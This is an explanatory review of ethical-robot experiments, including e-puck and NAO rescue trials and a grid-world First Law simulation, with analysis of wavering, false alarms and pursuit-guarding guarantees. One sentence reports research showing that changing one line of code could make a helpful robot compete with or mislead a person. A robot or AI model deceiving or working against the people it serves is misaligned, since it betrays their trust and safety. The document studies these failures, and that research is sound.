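Whoever sets the values therefore decides how much injury a rescue may cause. If the robot were heavy enough to kill the human in a collision, "ahead and right" would also score 10 for the human. The human's values would then all be equal, so the robot would keep itself safe and let the human fall.

With 30 candidate actions, the real robot needed a formula instead of a handwritten table. Winfield and colleagues used potential functions, which assign every point in the arena a number for how desirable it is. One function gives better ratings to points near the robot's goal. A second, stronger function does the same for points that bring the robot closer to a person, but it applies only when the simulation predicts imminent danger to that person. The engine adds the two values at each grid point and then accounts for the predicted danger to everyone.

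### Three trials

The robot was alone in the first trial, and its start and goal positions would have led it straight into the hole without the engine. With the engine, it avoided the hole in every run.

In the second trial, a proxy human drove towards the hole, and the robot rescued it every time. In a typical run, the engine detected the danger about four seconds after the start, and the robot left its route and intercepted the proxy human less than two seconds later. The proxy human swerved away from the hole, and the robot continued to its goal.

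This success depended on how the proxy human was built. The robot drove close enough to trigger the proxy's collision avoidance, without pushing or holding it. A person might step round the robot and carry on towards the hole. The proxy also headed for the hole in every run, so the trial could not reveal false alarms, in which a robot intervenes when the person was not going to be harmed.

The third trial added another proxy human. Both started at the same distance from the hole and pointed towards it. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014), an article by Winfield, gives the results of the 33 runs:

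| Proxy humans rescued | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14 | 42% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
| Both | 3 | 9% |

The robot rescued at least one of the two proxy humans in about 58% of runs. It rescued neither in the other 14, although Winfield says there was clearly time to save one. The videos showed the robot starting towards one proxy human, detecting the other almost immediately and turning towards it. In one failed run, the engine had detected both dangers by 5.7 seconds, and by 10.5 seconds the robot had missed its chance to save either.

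### Wavering between two people

The engine does not store its previous decision. Winfield and colleagues present this as an advantage when there is one person to rescue. The proxy human does not drive in a perfectly straight line, but each cycle starts from a fresh measurement, so the prediction error shrinks as the robot approaches. When two people are in equal danger, however, the robot can abandon a rescue it began half a second earlier.

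Another problem is that each simulation predicts the result of following one action for ten seconds, but the robot may follow it for only half a second before the next cycle selects a different one. In simulation, driving to either the person on the left or the person on the right may lead to a rescue, but the engine never simulates alternating between them, which may save nobody.

Suppose the robot is midway between two people, six seconds' drive from each, and both will reach the hole in eight seconds. The robot has two seconds to spare. Driving the wrong way for half a second uses up a full second, because the robot also has to drive back. If it does this three times, it will be too late to save either person, even if turning round takes no time.

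Noise helps by keeping the two dangers from being exactly equal, since the robots never start in precisely the same positions or at the same moment. If one proxy human is slightly ahead, the robot may predict danger for that one alone in a given cycle and set off before the other comes within the ten-second limit. After the first rescue, only one proxy human is still in danger, as in the second trial, and the robot occasionally has time to save that one too.

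Winfield and colleagues decided against adding a rule for choosing between the two people because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. That is reasonable for a rule about whom to save, such as one that favours children, but it is less convincing as a reason to let the robot keep switching between the two. A rule to finish the rescue it has begun favours neither person in advance and would probably have prevented some of the failures.

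Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, treats wavering as a general fault of robots that replan often. He describes a set of robot "neuroses", behaviours that follow logically from a robot's own calculations but look counterproductive to an observer. In "corridor thrashing", for example, a robot faces two passages whose costs differ by only 1–2%. A tiny change in the estimates reverses their order each time the robot replans, so it goes back and forth at the entrance. In A* search, a rounding error in f or the order in which the program stores its list of states can change the first step. Howard uses "First Law" as engineering shorthand for avoiding harm and reaching people quickly, and he counts the time lost to wavering against it.

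Howard traces most of these faults to a combination of near ties between plans, frequent replanning and no commitment to the plan already under way. All three conditions were present in the trial with two proxy humans. Yet Howard blames small random variations for wavering, while Winfield and colleagues credit them with rescues. The effects probably differ because a difference in starting position lasts for the whole run and keeps favouring the same person, whereas a rounding or tracking error can change with every cycle and reverse the ranking of the plans each time.

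Howard's main remedies are to commit the robot to the next few steps and to require a margin before it switches:

c_new ≤ c_committed − Δ

Here c_new is the cost of the new plan, c_committed is the cost of the current plan, and Δ is the smallest improvement worth switching for. If the current plan costs 20 and Δ is 2, the robot switches only to a plan that costs 18 or less. It can drop the current plan early if that plan becomes unsafe, if a much better one appears, or if new observations show that the options are no longer nearly equal.

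These remedies are plausible, but Howard did not test them. His only simulation concerns a different problem, in which a robot avoids a short route because of a bad experience there and, in one case, takes 12 moves instead of 10. He also warns that such fixes can miss a series of brief near ties that are each too minor to trigger a detector but together delay help for a long time. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) offers some mathematical support for commitment, although it models broken plans, not ties. If every revision carries a penalty, the best policy can be to continue with a plan that the agent would not choose if it were starting over.

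Commitment to a rescue is harder to get right when people are moving, because every cycle brings new observations and the designer has to decide which ones justify abandoning the rescue. A robot that commits too firmly may keep driving towards somebody who has already turned away from the hole.

### An ethical layer on humanoid robots

In 2017 Vanderelst and Winfield applied the approach to two NAO humanoid robots and extended it to all three Laws. One robot had the ethical layer and the other was the proxy human. They walked in a 3 by 2.5 metre arena that had a small table at each of two places, A and B. The program labelled one of these places dangerous. The proxy human could give the other robot a spoken order to go to either place.

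*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the e-puck's engine divided the space into a grid and simulated every point, whereas the NAO's simulated only a small sample of options. To choose the sample, the NAO first has to work out where the proxy human is going. It measures the angle between the proxy human's gaze and the direction of each table, and takes the table with the smaller angle as the goal.

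This method of goal inference suited the experiment because the robots were programmed to turn their heads towards their goals, but people often look at things they are not walking towards. The method also always selects one of the two tables, even if the angles are almost equal or the person is going somewhere else. Some other planners instead keep a probability for each possible goal.

The robot then considers up to five destinations: the two tables and three equally spaced points along the straight line from the proxy human to its inferred goal. The robot could intercept the proxy human at any of these three points. It discards any destination that it cannot reach before the proxy human does, and if the proxy human is standing still, it considers only the tables. Alvarez and colleagues later adapted this approach to their grid world.

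The Simulation Module, one of the layer's two main parts, predicts where both robots would end up for each option. It moves them in straight lines at their estimated speeds. If they come within half a metre of each other, it assumes that both will stop, and this is how the robot expects to block the proxy human. It then rates the proxy human's safety as

S(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

where d is the predicted final distance from the dangerous place in metres. The result is about 0.08 at the dangerous place itself, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and almost 1 at a metre. The same formula rates the robot's own safety.

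The Evaluation Module, the other main part, combines these ratings into a single score. If the proxy human's safety is above 0.75, the score depends on the robot's own safety and on whether it follows an order. Otherwise, the score depends only on the proxy human's safety. The formula gives a safety of 0.75 at about 36 centimetres from a hazard, so the robot treats a person within that distance as being in danger. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants in the formula arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar results.

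The layer runs about once a second and enforces the best option only if it scores at least 0.2 higher than the next best. Vanderelst and Winfield added this margin to stop needless switching caused by noise. Unlike Howard's margin, it compares the two best options with each other, not with the plan under way. If two rescues were almost equally good, the rule, taken literally, would enforce neither, and the robot would carry on with whatever it was doing.

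### Four experiments and their limits

Vanderelst and Winfield ran four experiments to check that the Laws took priority in the right order. They used the same code throughout and changed only the starting goals, which place was dangerous, and whether the proxy human gave an order.

| Experiment | Situation | What the robot did | Priority tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | The robot's initial goal is the dangerous place, B. The proxy human stands still and gives no order. | It went to A, the safe place | The Third Law applies when the other two are not at stake |
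| 2. Obedience | As in experiment 1, but the proxy human orders the robot to go to B. | It went to B despite the danger | Second Law over Third |
| 3. Human safety | The proxy human walks towards A, which is now the dangerous place. The robot's initial goal is B. | It stopped the proxy human, then went to B | First Law over Third |
| 4. Safety and obedience | As in experiment 3, but the proxy human orders the robot to go to B. | It stopped the proxy human first, then obeyed | First Law over Second |

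In experiment 3, the robot came closer to the dangerous place than the proxy human did, so it accepted some risk to itself. *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), an earlier version of the paper, also reports a variant of experiment 4 in which the proxy human was walking to a safe place. The robot obeyed the order and did not intervene. This is a useful but simple check against false alarms, because the robot knew which place was dangerous and had a clear signal of where the proxy human was going.

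The experiments show that one scoring rule can put the Laws in the intended order. They provide much less evidence about whether the robot could predict a person, because its model of the proxy human closely matched the proxy human's actual program. The model correctly assumed that the proxy human would walk straight to its goal and stop within half a metre of the robot. The robot also had plenty of time, because it could walk at 8 centimetres a second, while the proxy human could walk at only 3 and needed more than half a minute to cover a metre.

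The simulation differed from the program in assuming that an unblocked proxy human would walk all the way to the table, where its safety would be 0.08. In the program, collision detection stopped both robots half a metre from their goals, where the formula gives 0.92, which counts as safe. By the robot's own measure, the proxy human would have been safe without the rescue. The mismatch does not affect the test of priorities, since the danger was only a label, but a real robot with the same mismatch would interfere for no reason.

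The earlier version of the paper also describes how the layer could look for more options when none of the first ones is good enough. For example, if the simulation predicted that opening a door would hit someone, the layer could propose warning them first. The experiments did not test this, and the robot could save the proxy human only by blocking its path.

*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) later used a person's direction of movement to infer their goal, and showed that changing one line of code could make a helpful robot compete with the person or mislead them.

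### The slower person first

The earlier version of the architecture paper includes another experiment, which Vanderelst and Winfield left out of the 2017 article. They sent two proxy humans to different dangerous places without changing the robot's software. The robot saved the slower one, which was further from danger, whereas a sensible rescuer would first stop the one closer to danger and then try to reach the other.

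Vanderelst and Winfield explain that the layer selects the single action with the best outcome. It adds the two people's safety ratings, and a person stopped far from danger gets a higher rating than one stopped at the last moment. Suppose the robot could stop the faster person 30 centimetres from danger or the slower one a metre away, and that the other person would then reach the danger. Saving the faster person scores 0.62 + 0.08 = 0.70, and saving the slower one scores 1.00 + 0.08 = 1.08. The layer does not evaluate saving the faster person and then going back for the slower one, because its list contains only single destinations.

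When the two proxy humans had the same programmed speed, noise again determined which one the robot tried to save, but this time because their actual speeds differed slightly at random and the robot consistently preferred the slower one. Vanderelst and Winfield had not foreseen this preference and acknowledged that people could regard the result as unethical. They argued that engineers should use formal verification to find such behaviour in advance. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield had begun to do this with a version of the 2014 engine in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015).

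## A grid-world robot that searches for a way to block a person

In 2017 Alvarez and five other master's students at the University of Bergen, with their supervisor, Marija Slavkovik, rebuilt part of the NAO experiments as a computer simulation. They kept the robot with an ethical layer and the person walking towards danger, but replaced the arena with a grid on which any tile could be dangerous. They wanted to see how particular choices in the code would change the robot's behaviour, and in a simulation they could move the hazards and add people without changing any hardware.

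The main grid is 15 by 15 tiles. The dangerous tiles are "lava", which harms both the robot and the person. Each has a goal tile and uses A* to find a route to it. The robot's route always avoids lava, but the person's can cross it. Each turn, the person moves one tile, and then the robot does.

Alvarez and colleagues programmed only the First Law explicitly. The Second Law does not apply because the person cannot give orders. The robot protects itself only because its route-finding avoids lava, and it never has to choose between its own safety and the person's. Alvarez and colleagues suggest a future version could let the robot sacrifice itself by standing on a lava tile to block the person's way.

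### Three definitions

The program needs a definition for each part of the Law:

- A robot injures a human if it moves into a tile that the human occupies.
- It allows a human to come to harm if it lets the human move into a dangerous tile.
- Inaction means not attempting to stop the human.

The first definition makes the injury clause easy to obey, because the robot only has to treat the person's tile as a wall. But it covers only direct contact. If the robot blocks a safe tile and the person walks around it into lava, the robot has caused the harm, but under these definitions it has at most allowed the harm.

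This definition also removes the e-puck's conflict between avoiding a collision and preventing a fall. On the grid, the robot blocks a person without touching them, so a rescue never counts as an injury and the two clauses of the First Law never conflict.

Under the second definition, a person is either harmed or unharmed, so someone standing beside the lava is unharmed until they step into it. The definition doesn't account for a 30% chance of harm, but the robot has to act before the harm occurs, based on a guess about where the person is going. Alvarez and colleagues therefore had to add levels of danger, which appear in neither the Law nor their three definitions.

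The third definition excuses a robot that tries and fails, but it can be too strict when two people are in danger. A robot that goes to one may make no attempt to stop the other, and if the rule applies to each person separately, the robot breaks it whichever person it chooses. Alvarez and colleagues ask how much effort should be enough but do not settle the question.

### One turn of the program

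The program has three layers. The lowest holds the map, the middle one is the robot's ordinary controller, and the top one is the ethical layer. A turn runs as follows:

1. The person moves one tile.
2. The controller proposes the robot's next step along its route to its own goal.
3. Before the robot moves, the evaluation module predicts the outcome, using models of the controller, the person and the world. It produces a number for the danger the person will be in if they carry on as they are.
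4. If the person is not in danger, the robot takes the proposed step. Otherwise, the generation module makes a new plan to intercept the person, and the robot takes the first step of that plan.

Suppose the person has just reached tile (4,8) and is walking east towards lava at (10,8). The robot is at (9,12) and was about to walk west to its own goal. The evaluation module detects the danger, and the generation module plans a new route. Alvarez and colleagues do not specify how the program picks the tile to block, so suppose it picks (9,8), the last safe tile before the lava. The robot gets there in four moves, when the person is at (7,8). The person takes one more step and is then blocked.

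The grid robot checks the one step it was already going to take and looks for an alternative only if the check fails. The NAO first generates several options and then compares their predicted outcomes. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes another robot that works like the NAO. The robot's governor receives several suggested tasks with their simulated outcomes and uses Asimov's Laws to mark which task is preferable to which.

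This saves computation, but the robot may start a rescue that cannot work. The NAO discards any interception point that the person would reach first, but Alvarez and colleagues describe no such test. They leave to future versions the problem of people who are too far away to save.

### Guessing danger from facing and distance

The robot has information on which of four directions the person is facing, whether there is lava in that direction, and how far away the lava is. It has no information on the person's goal or route. The direction the person faces replaces the gaze that the NAO used, but it gives less information because the robot doesn't use it to choose between possible goals.

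A robot that considers only which way a person is facing can miss that they are heading for lava. Suppose someone walks from (1,1) to a lava tile at (4,4), alternating between one step east and one step north. They face along rows 1, 2 and 3 on their steps east, and up columns 2 and 3 on their first two steps north, and none of these contains the lava. They face the lava only on the last step, which takes them into it.

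This is an ordinary route for A* to produce. There are 20 shortest routes between those two tiles, each six moves long, and which one the person takes depends on how the program breaks ties. So even a robot that knew the person's goal could not be sure of the route.

Alvarez and colleagues noticed the zigzag problem and addressed it by adding a danger threshold, the distance from lava at which the robot treats a person as being in danger. But they describe the rule inconsistently. At one point they write that the person must be facing lava and within a certain distance of it, which would still miss the person on the zigzag route. Later they explain the threshold as if distance alone were enough. The rule has to work this way to catch that person, but it also makes the robot react to people who are merely passing.

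### Scenario A: one person

In the first scenario, one person walks towards lava on the large grid. The robot rates the danger as low when the person is six tiles from the lava and high at four tiles or fewer. With only one person to protect, it intervenes at low danger, so the higher level makes no difference.

The robot first heads towards its own goal. After the person's fourth move, it changes course, intercepts the person, and later continues to its goal. If the person was walking straight at the lava, they must have started ten tiles away.

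It is unclear why the rescue lasts. The person's goal has not changed, and Alvarez and colleagues do not explain what the person does once the robot has left. On open ground, walking round a single blocked tile takes only two extra moves. In describing the second scenario, they say that the robot stops treating people as endangered once they are "saved", but they don't define the word. The program may count an interception as a permanent rescue.

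The robot needs the early warning because it is no faster than the person. Suppose the person has just moved to a tile D steps from the lava and is walking straight towards it. There are D − 1 safe tiles left in front of them and the robot moves next, so it gets D − 1 moves before the person can step onto the last safe tile. It can block the way only if it can reach that tile in those moves.

A larger threshold gives the robot more time but also makes it suspicious of more of the grid. If distance alone triggers the alarm, a single lava tile with enough room around it puts 2D(D + 1) other tiles within the threshold:

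| Danger threshold, D | How close the robot must be to the last safe tile | Tiles that count as dangerous around one lava tile |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 moves | 84 |
| 4 | 3 moves | 40 |
| 2 | 1 move | 12 |
| 1 | Too late to block | 4 |

At a threshold of six, one lava tile in the middle of the grid makes the robot treat a person as endangered on 84 of the other 224 tiles (37.5%).

### Scenario B: two people

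The second scenario has one robot and two people on a smaller grid. Here high danger means one tile from the lava and low danger means two. The robot checks its list of people and goes to the one in greater danger. If both are in equal danger, it goes to the one listed last. In the run that Alvarez and colleagues illustrate, the robot failed to save the person labelled Human2.

The paper reports that with these settings the robot always considered both people to be in at least low danger until they were saved, died or reached their goals. The robot therefore can't use low danger to choose whom to help, and it follows the tie rule until somebody is one tile from the lava.

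By then it may be too late, because the robot cannot block a person whose next step is into the lava, as the table shows. If saving someone means standing in front of them, the rule can make the robot leave a person it could still save for one it can't. The e-puck failed to save people because it wavered between two equal dangers, and this robot could do the same even without measurement noise. Alvarez and colleagues do not report whether this is why the robot failed to save Human2.

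Winfield and colleagues declined to add a rule like the tie rule without an ethical reason. On the grid, a person's place in a list can determine whether the robot tries to save them. The fixed order does at least stop the robot from switching between two people while they are in equal danger. Ranking people by their distance from danger also seems more sensible than the NAO's accidental preference for the slower person, but the program would first have to check whether the robot could reach them in time.

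Alvarez and colleagues present this scenario as a recreation of the one in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, which used a 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the centre. In the original, each person had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step, and the robot could travel any distance in a straight line in one move. In the new version, people follow fixed routes and the robot moves one tile at a time. These changes make the people more predictable but give the robot much less time to reach them, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

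### Stopping a person who was safe

In the most informative run, a variation on scenario A, Alvarez and colleagues reduced the lava to two tiles and moved the person's goal two tiles north, so that the person would reach it without stepping on lava. The robot still tried to stop the person, whose route passed close to the lava.

This was a false alarm, but the robot had followed its rules. It had not entered the person's tile, and nobody had stepped into lava. The run would pass a check against the three definitions, because none of them counts needless obstruction as a fault.

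The same error can occur when a person walks round lava to avoid it. To the robot, they may look just like someone about to step in, because both are close to the lava. Alvarez and colleagues suggest letting the robot watch a person for a safe period before it intervenes. That could help, but a person who really is walking towards lava gets one tile closer each turn the robot watches. A robot five moves from the last safe tile has no turns to spare for watching once the person comes within six tiles.

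### Compared with the physical robots

The three experiments make different assumptions about the person and the robot:

| | E-puck, Winfield and colleagues | NAO, Vanderelst and Winfield | Grid, Alvarez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the danger is | One hole | One of two known places | Any tile marked as lava |
| How the robot predicts the person | Extends their present speed and heading for ten seconds | Uses gaze to pick one of two goals, then assumes a straight path | Uses facing and distance from lava |
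| Speed | Robot somewhat faster | Robot more than twice as fast | Equal |
| What the person does when blocked | Swerves away | Stops | Cannot enter the robot's tile; any further reaction is unspecified |
| Noise | In movement and timing | In movement and tracking | None described |

Alvarez and colleagues consider their version more realistic because the robot can never be certain that the person is heading for danger. The NAO knew the two possible goals but had to infer which one the person had chosen, so they overstate the contrast when they write that it knew the person's goal from the start. Still, picking one of two tables is far easier than guessing a destination among more than 200 tiles, and the grid robot cannot make up for a late guess by moving faster.

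In other respects the grid is easier. The robot has everyone's exact position and always gets a move after each of the person's moves, whereas a real person doesn't wait for the robot to respond. The grid robot can also intervene only by getting in the way. In a separate experiment, Vanderelst and Winfield let a NAO wave its arms and point to the correct one of two buttons, although in its model the person always followed the advice.

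### How much the simulations prove

The work was an independent student project, and Alvarez and colleagues call their contribution "perhaps modest". They ran both scenarios many times, changing the starting positions and the number and location of the lava tiles. They do not report the number of runs or how many people the robot saved, whereas even the small e-puck experiment with two people gave results for all 33 runs.

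This was common in the field. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that more than half of the papers in their survey had only an informal evaluation or none at all, and that few included source code. Bremner and colleagues describe most earlier implementations as initial proofs of principle. Unlike most, Alvarez and colleagues published a link to their code.

A success rate would have been fairly easy to obtain. There are at most 225 × 224 = 50,400 ways to place one robot and one person on the large grid. For a given arrangement of lava and goals, a program could run every placement and count the missed rescues and false alarms. Without such a count, the successful rescues show only that the method can work from some starting positions.

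The failures are stronger evidence, because a single example can show that a program can go wrong. One false alarm shows that the robot can obstruct a safe person while following its definitions, and one lost person shows that it can fail when two people need help. Neither example shows how often such failures would happen, on the grid or anywhere else.

Everyone in these simulations also kept the same goal throughout, including the person the robot stopped for no reason. Alvarez and colleagues argue that people can change their minds too late for a robot to react, but they never simulated a person who did.

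## What goes wrong when the person changes course

In discussing their grid-world experiments, Alvarez and colleagues argue that a robot can read a person's intention correctly and still fail to save them. Someone sets out along a safe path, and the robot correctly predicts that they mean to stay on it. Then the person changes their mind, too late for the robot to react. The prediction was correct when the robot made it, so reading the person's intention better at that moment would not have helped.

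Alvarez and colleagues argue this but did not test it, which they could have done by moving a person's goal onto the lava partway through a run. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield came closer to a test, because people on their 5 by 5 grid turned towards the hole at random, but their robot was so fast that a late turn made little difference. Some turns must come too late, given how fast the robot and the person can move, and no experiment is needed to show that. But a simulation in which the programmer decides when people turn cannot measure how often they actually turn like this.

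### Three causes of the same failure

A person may step into the lava while the robot is busy elsewhere for at least three reasons, and each has a different remedy.

The robot may have misread a goal that never changed. *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents* (Kasumba, Yu and colleagues, 2024) measures how long such a mistake can last using worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps someone can take before their route reveals their goal. Suppose a person at (1,1) is heading either for lava at (7,1) or for a safe tile at (7,3). Five steps east along the bottom row fit a shortest route to either tile, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 5. The sixth step reveals the goal, but if the goal is the lava, that step takes the person into it.

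Kasumba and colleagues use a program that looks for tiles to block or unblock so that the routes to different goals separate sooner. In the lava example, a wall from (2,2) to (6,2) would reduce the measure to zero, because the shortest route to the safe tile would then start north and the shortest route to the lava would start east. Their experiments with human subjects confirmed that redesigned layouts can make people's goals easier to infer.

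Research on robots that hide their goals deals with the same difficulty, but with the robot as the one being observed. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) mentions a radius around each goal within which that goal becomes the most likely one to an observer. According to *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), Masters and Sardina observed that every path has a last deceptive point, even if that point is the start. A person can mislead a robot in this way without meaning to. A robot that waits until the lava is the person's most likely goal will arrive too late if it needed to set off while the person was still outside the lava's radius.

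A person on a zigzag path also has a fixed goal. The robot could have detected that they were getting closer to the lava with every move, even though they were not facing it. The danger threshold detects this kind of approach, but it also causes false alarms.

A real change of goal is harder to handle because the person's movements may not reveal it before the turn. One way to tell the three causes apart is to ask whether the robot would have coped if somebody had told it the person's goal at the start.

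| Cause | Would knowing the original goal have helped? | What could reduce the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reading of a fixed goal | Yes | Better goal inference, or a layout in which routes separate early |
| Zigzag path | Yes | Using distance or the whole route instead of facing |
| Real change of goal | No | Being close enough to react after the turn |

A robot might also estimate how likely people are to change their goals, as some later planners do, but it would still need enough time to act on the estimate.

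### How late is too late

Alvarez and colleagues do not calculate how late a turn can be. The calculation here uses their rules, with equal speeds and the person moving first.

Suppose the person turns when they are d moves from entering the lava. The robot sees the turn only after the first step. The person is then d − 2 moves from the last safe tile in front of the lava, and it is the robot's turn. It can block that tile only if

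robot's distance from the last safe tile ≤ d − 2

where the distance is in moves. Take a person who is walking north past (4,8) towards a safe goal and suddenly turns east, towards lava at (10,8). Here d is 6, so the robot must be within four moves of (9,8). A robot at (9,12) reaches the tile just in time, when the person is at (8,8). A robot at (9,13) is one move too late.

Blocking the person earlier on the route does not relax the condition. If the robot can reach an earlier tile before the person, it can also stay ahead of them and reach the last safe tile in time.

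If d is 2, the first step puts the person on the last safe tile, and if d is 1, it puts them in the lava. The robot can't react in time in either case. Even a much faster robot would fail, because it gets no turn to use its speed. A robot that could sacrifice itself by standing on the lava tile would have one more move, which might save the person when d is 2.

The limit is tighter if the first step is ambiguous, since an eastward step may be part of a safe route to the north-east. If the robot needs to see k steps before it recognises the turn, it has only d − 1 − k moves left. With d = 6 and k = 3, it has two moves left.

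The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a person can walk around a single blocker. If the robot stays at (9,8), the person at (8,8) can go through (8,9), (9,9) and (10,9) and enter the lava from the north on the fourth move. To prevent this, the robot has to keep moving with the person.

### Missed rescues against false alarms

The robot can prepare for a late turn by setting off before the person turns. Suppose it is eight moves from the tile it would have to block. To be sure of arriving first, it must set off whenever a person comes within nine tiles of the lava, whichever way they are walking, because they could turn on their next step. With a single lava tile in the middle of the 15 by 15 grid, the robot would have to set off for a person on any of 164 of the other 224 tiles, or about 73%.

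Alvarez and colleagues describe the choice of threshold as a trade-off. A small threshold risks missed rescues, in which the robot recognises the danger too late, and a large one risks false alarms. They do not estimate how often either error would happen.

Suppose that 100 people pass within the threshold and 2 of them would turn towards the lava. If the robot stops everyone, it makes at most 2 rescues, at a cost of 98 false alarms. It may make fewer, because it can still arrive too late or let somebody walk round it. If p is the share of people who would turn and s is the share of those whom the robot saves, the number of false alarms for each successful rescue is

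(1 − p) / (p × s)

When p is 0.02, the robot obstructs 49 safe people for each person it saves if every rescue succeeds, and 98 if half do. If only one person in a thousand would turn, it obstructs at least 999. This ratio rises as people become more careful.

Better sensors would not necessarily improve these figures. If all 100 people look alike until two of them turn, the robot has no basis for stopping only those two. It could wait for the first step towards the lava, which would spare most of the others, but it would then again have d − 2 moves. How many false alarms are acceptable for each rescue depends on how bad being stopped is for the people concerned.

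### What a guarantee would require

Another approach is to find positions from which the robot can protect the person whatever they do, so that it doesn't have to guess. Chen, Zhou and Tomlin (2016) study this kind of problem in *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Games via Pairwise Outcomes*. In a reach-avoid game, an attacker tries to reach a target, and a defender tries to catch the attacker first or delay them forever. For the First Law, the person is the attacker and the lava is the target, although the person means no harm.

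With one attacker and one defender, each starting position lets one of them win however well the other plays. Where the defender can win, it needs to know where the attacker is but does not need to predict where they will go. Its guarantee therefore holds even if it misreads the attacker's goal, or if the attacker zigzags or changes their mind.

The version closest to the grid world is the guarding game in Šámal and Valla (2011), *The guarding game is E-complete*. Guards and an intruder take turns moving along a network of connected points. The intruder wins by entering a protected region at a point where no guard is standing, so the guards have to block the way, as the grid robot does. For small cases, a program can find the winner by working backwards. Applied to the robot, the method is:

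1. Mark every position in which the person is in the lava as lost.
2. Where it is the person's turn, mark the position as lost if any of their moves leads to a lost position.
3. Where it is the robot's turn, mark the position as lost if all of its moves lead to lost positions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing new to mark.

The robot can protect the person forever from any unmarked position. Šámal and Valla show that there are at most 2|V|^(c+1) positions, where |V| is the number of points and c is the number of guards. For 225 tiles, the limit is 101,250 with one robot, which an ordinary computer can easily handle, and about 23 million with two. They also prove that when the number of guards is not fixed, the time needed can grow almost exponentially with the size of the problem.

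The case of one lava tile on open ground is simple enough to work out by hand. The robot has to keep the person off all eight surrounding tiles, including the four at the corners. A person on a corner tile is next to two of the four tiles from which they could step into the lava, and the robot can block only one of those two.

The robot's post is whichever of the eight tiles is nearest to the person. Each time the person moves one tile, the post moves by at most one tile, so a robot of equal speed can stay on it and will already be there when the person tries to step onto one of the eight tiles. If the person is D moves from the nearest of the eight tiles, the robot can also be up to D − 1 moves from its post, as long as its way back is clear. When the person is directly in front of one side of the lava, D − 1 equals d − 2. The guarantee is possible because the robot now has to meet that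 limit before the person turns.

This strategy closes eight tiles to people, whereas a danger threshold of six makes the robot flag anyone on 84 tiles. The strategy is much less intrusive, but the robot can do little other work while somebody is near, much as Weld and Etzioni feared.

An edge is harder to guard when it is not a shortest path between its ends. Lu and Wang (2018), in *A note on 1-guardable graphs in the cops and robber game*, start from Aigner and Fromme's lemma that one guard can protect a shortest path between two points, so that anyone who steps onto it is caught on the next move. If the path is not a shortest one, an intruder can take a short cut and outrun a guard who stays on it. This could happen at a U-shaped pool of lava, where a person can cross the open end while the robot walks round the inside. *Cops and Robbers on Graphs without Long or Short Holes* (2026) extends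 the lemma to some paths that are not shortest, but only for certain kinds of network.

### Guarding in open space

Similar results hold when people and robots can move in any direction. In 1965, Rufus Isaacs introduced the target-guarding problem, in which a guard and an intruder move at the same speed. Venkatesan and Sinha's *The Target Guarding Problem Revisited* explains that the perpendicular bisector of the segment joining the two players separates the points each can reach first. The guard can protect a target that lies entirely on the guard's side.

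If the guard is faster, the boundary is a circle around the intruder, known as an Apollonius circle. Its radius is

R = r × ν / (1 − ν²)

where r is the distance between the players and ν is the intruder's speed divided by the guard's. Suppose a robot is twice as fast as a person and six metres away. The radius is four metres, and the circle reaches two metres from the person in the robot's direction and six metres in the opposite direction. If any lava lies inside the circle, the person can walk straight into it before the robot can catch them.

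On open ground with no obstacles, the robot can always succeed when the lava is outside the circle, even if the person keeps changing direction. Dorothy, Maity and colleagues (2021) prove this in *One Apollonius Circle is Enough for Many Pursuit-Evasion Games*. They give a strategy with which a faster guard (here, the robot) catches the intruder (the person) inside the original circle or as close to it as desired, whatever the intruder does. The distance between the two never exceeds its starting value, so the guard does not need to see any further than that.

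Two strategies that look sensible lose the guarantee. A guard who always heads for the intruder's current position lets the intruder reach places outside the original circle. A guard with two targets to protect may fail by always defending the one in greater danger. In a simulation by Dorothy and colleagues, the intruder ran straight ahead between the two targets, the guard kept switching from one to the other, and the intruder won. The e-puck wavered in a similar way between two people, but the simulated guard had only one intruder to follow. Dorothy and colleagues propose a strategy that changes direction smoothly, so the intruder cannot exploit the switching.

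### When no strategy is enough

No strategy can guarantee a rescue if the person can reach the lava before the robot can intervene. A person who is faster than the robot can eventually get past it from any starting position. Venkatesan and Sinha conclude that the slower guard should go to the target and wait there. That might work at a narrow doorway, but at the edge of a wide lava field the person can step in somewhere else.

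Extra people also weaken the guarantee. Chen and colleagues handle several players by finding which defenders can beat which attackers one to one, then pairing off as many as possible. With m pairs, the defenders can stop at least m attackers. With one robot and two people, m is at most 1, so the method can never guarantee that both are saved, although the robot might still save them. The method does help with wavering, because the number of guaranteed rescues never falls as long as each defender keeps using a winning strategy against its paired attacker.

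Computing the guarantee can be slow in continuous space. For one defender and one attacker on a flat area with obstacles, Chen and colleagues needed about 30 minutes on a laptop, because the program had to consider every combination of the two players' positions. The program does this once in advance and can then check a new position quickly. They also developed a method that needs less computation, which looks for a path around the target that the defender can hold. If both players are equally fast and the defender is already on the path, the main test is whether the attacker could reach either end first. The path method may miss some safe positions. In their example with four players on each side, the full calculation guaranteed that no attacker would get through, while the path method guaranteed only that at most one would.

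More realistic settings need further conditions. Yan, Mi and colleagues (2024), in *Pursuit Winning Strategies for Reach-Avoid Games with Polygonal Obstacles*, find positions from which defenders can win among obstacles without knowing the attacker's strategy. From some of these positions, the defenders must first move to where they can see the whole protected area. *Reach-Avoid Differential game with Reachability Analysis for UAVs* (2025) divides a drone game with nine variables into simpler games, and shows that an extra condition must hold for the defender to be sure of winning the original game.

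Many of these guarantees also let the defender win by catching the attacker. On the grid, the robot would catch a person by moving into their tile, which Alvarez and colleagues define as injury. Such a guarantee therefore carries over only if the robot can stop a person by coming close. The NAO did this with a proxy human, but the proxy was programmed to halt half a metre away, which a real person might not do.

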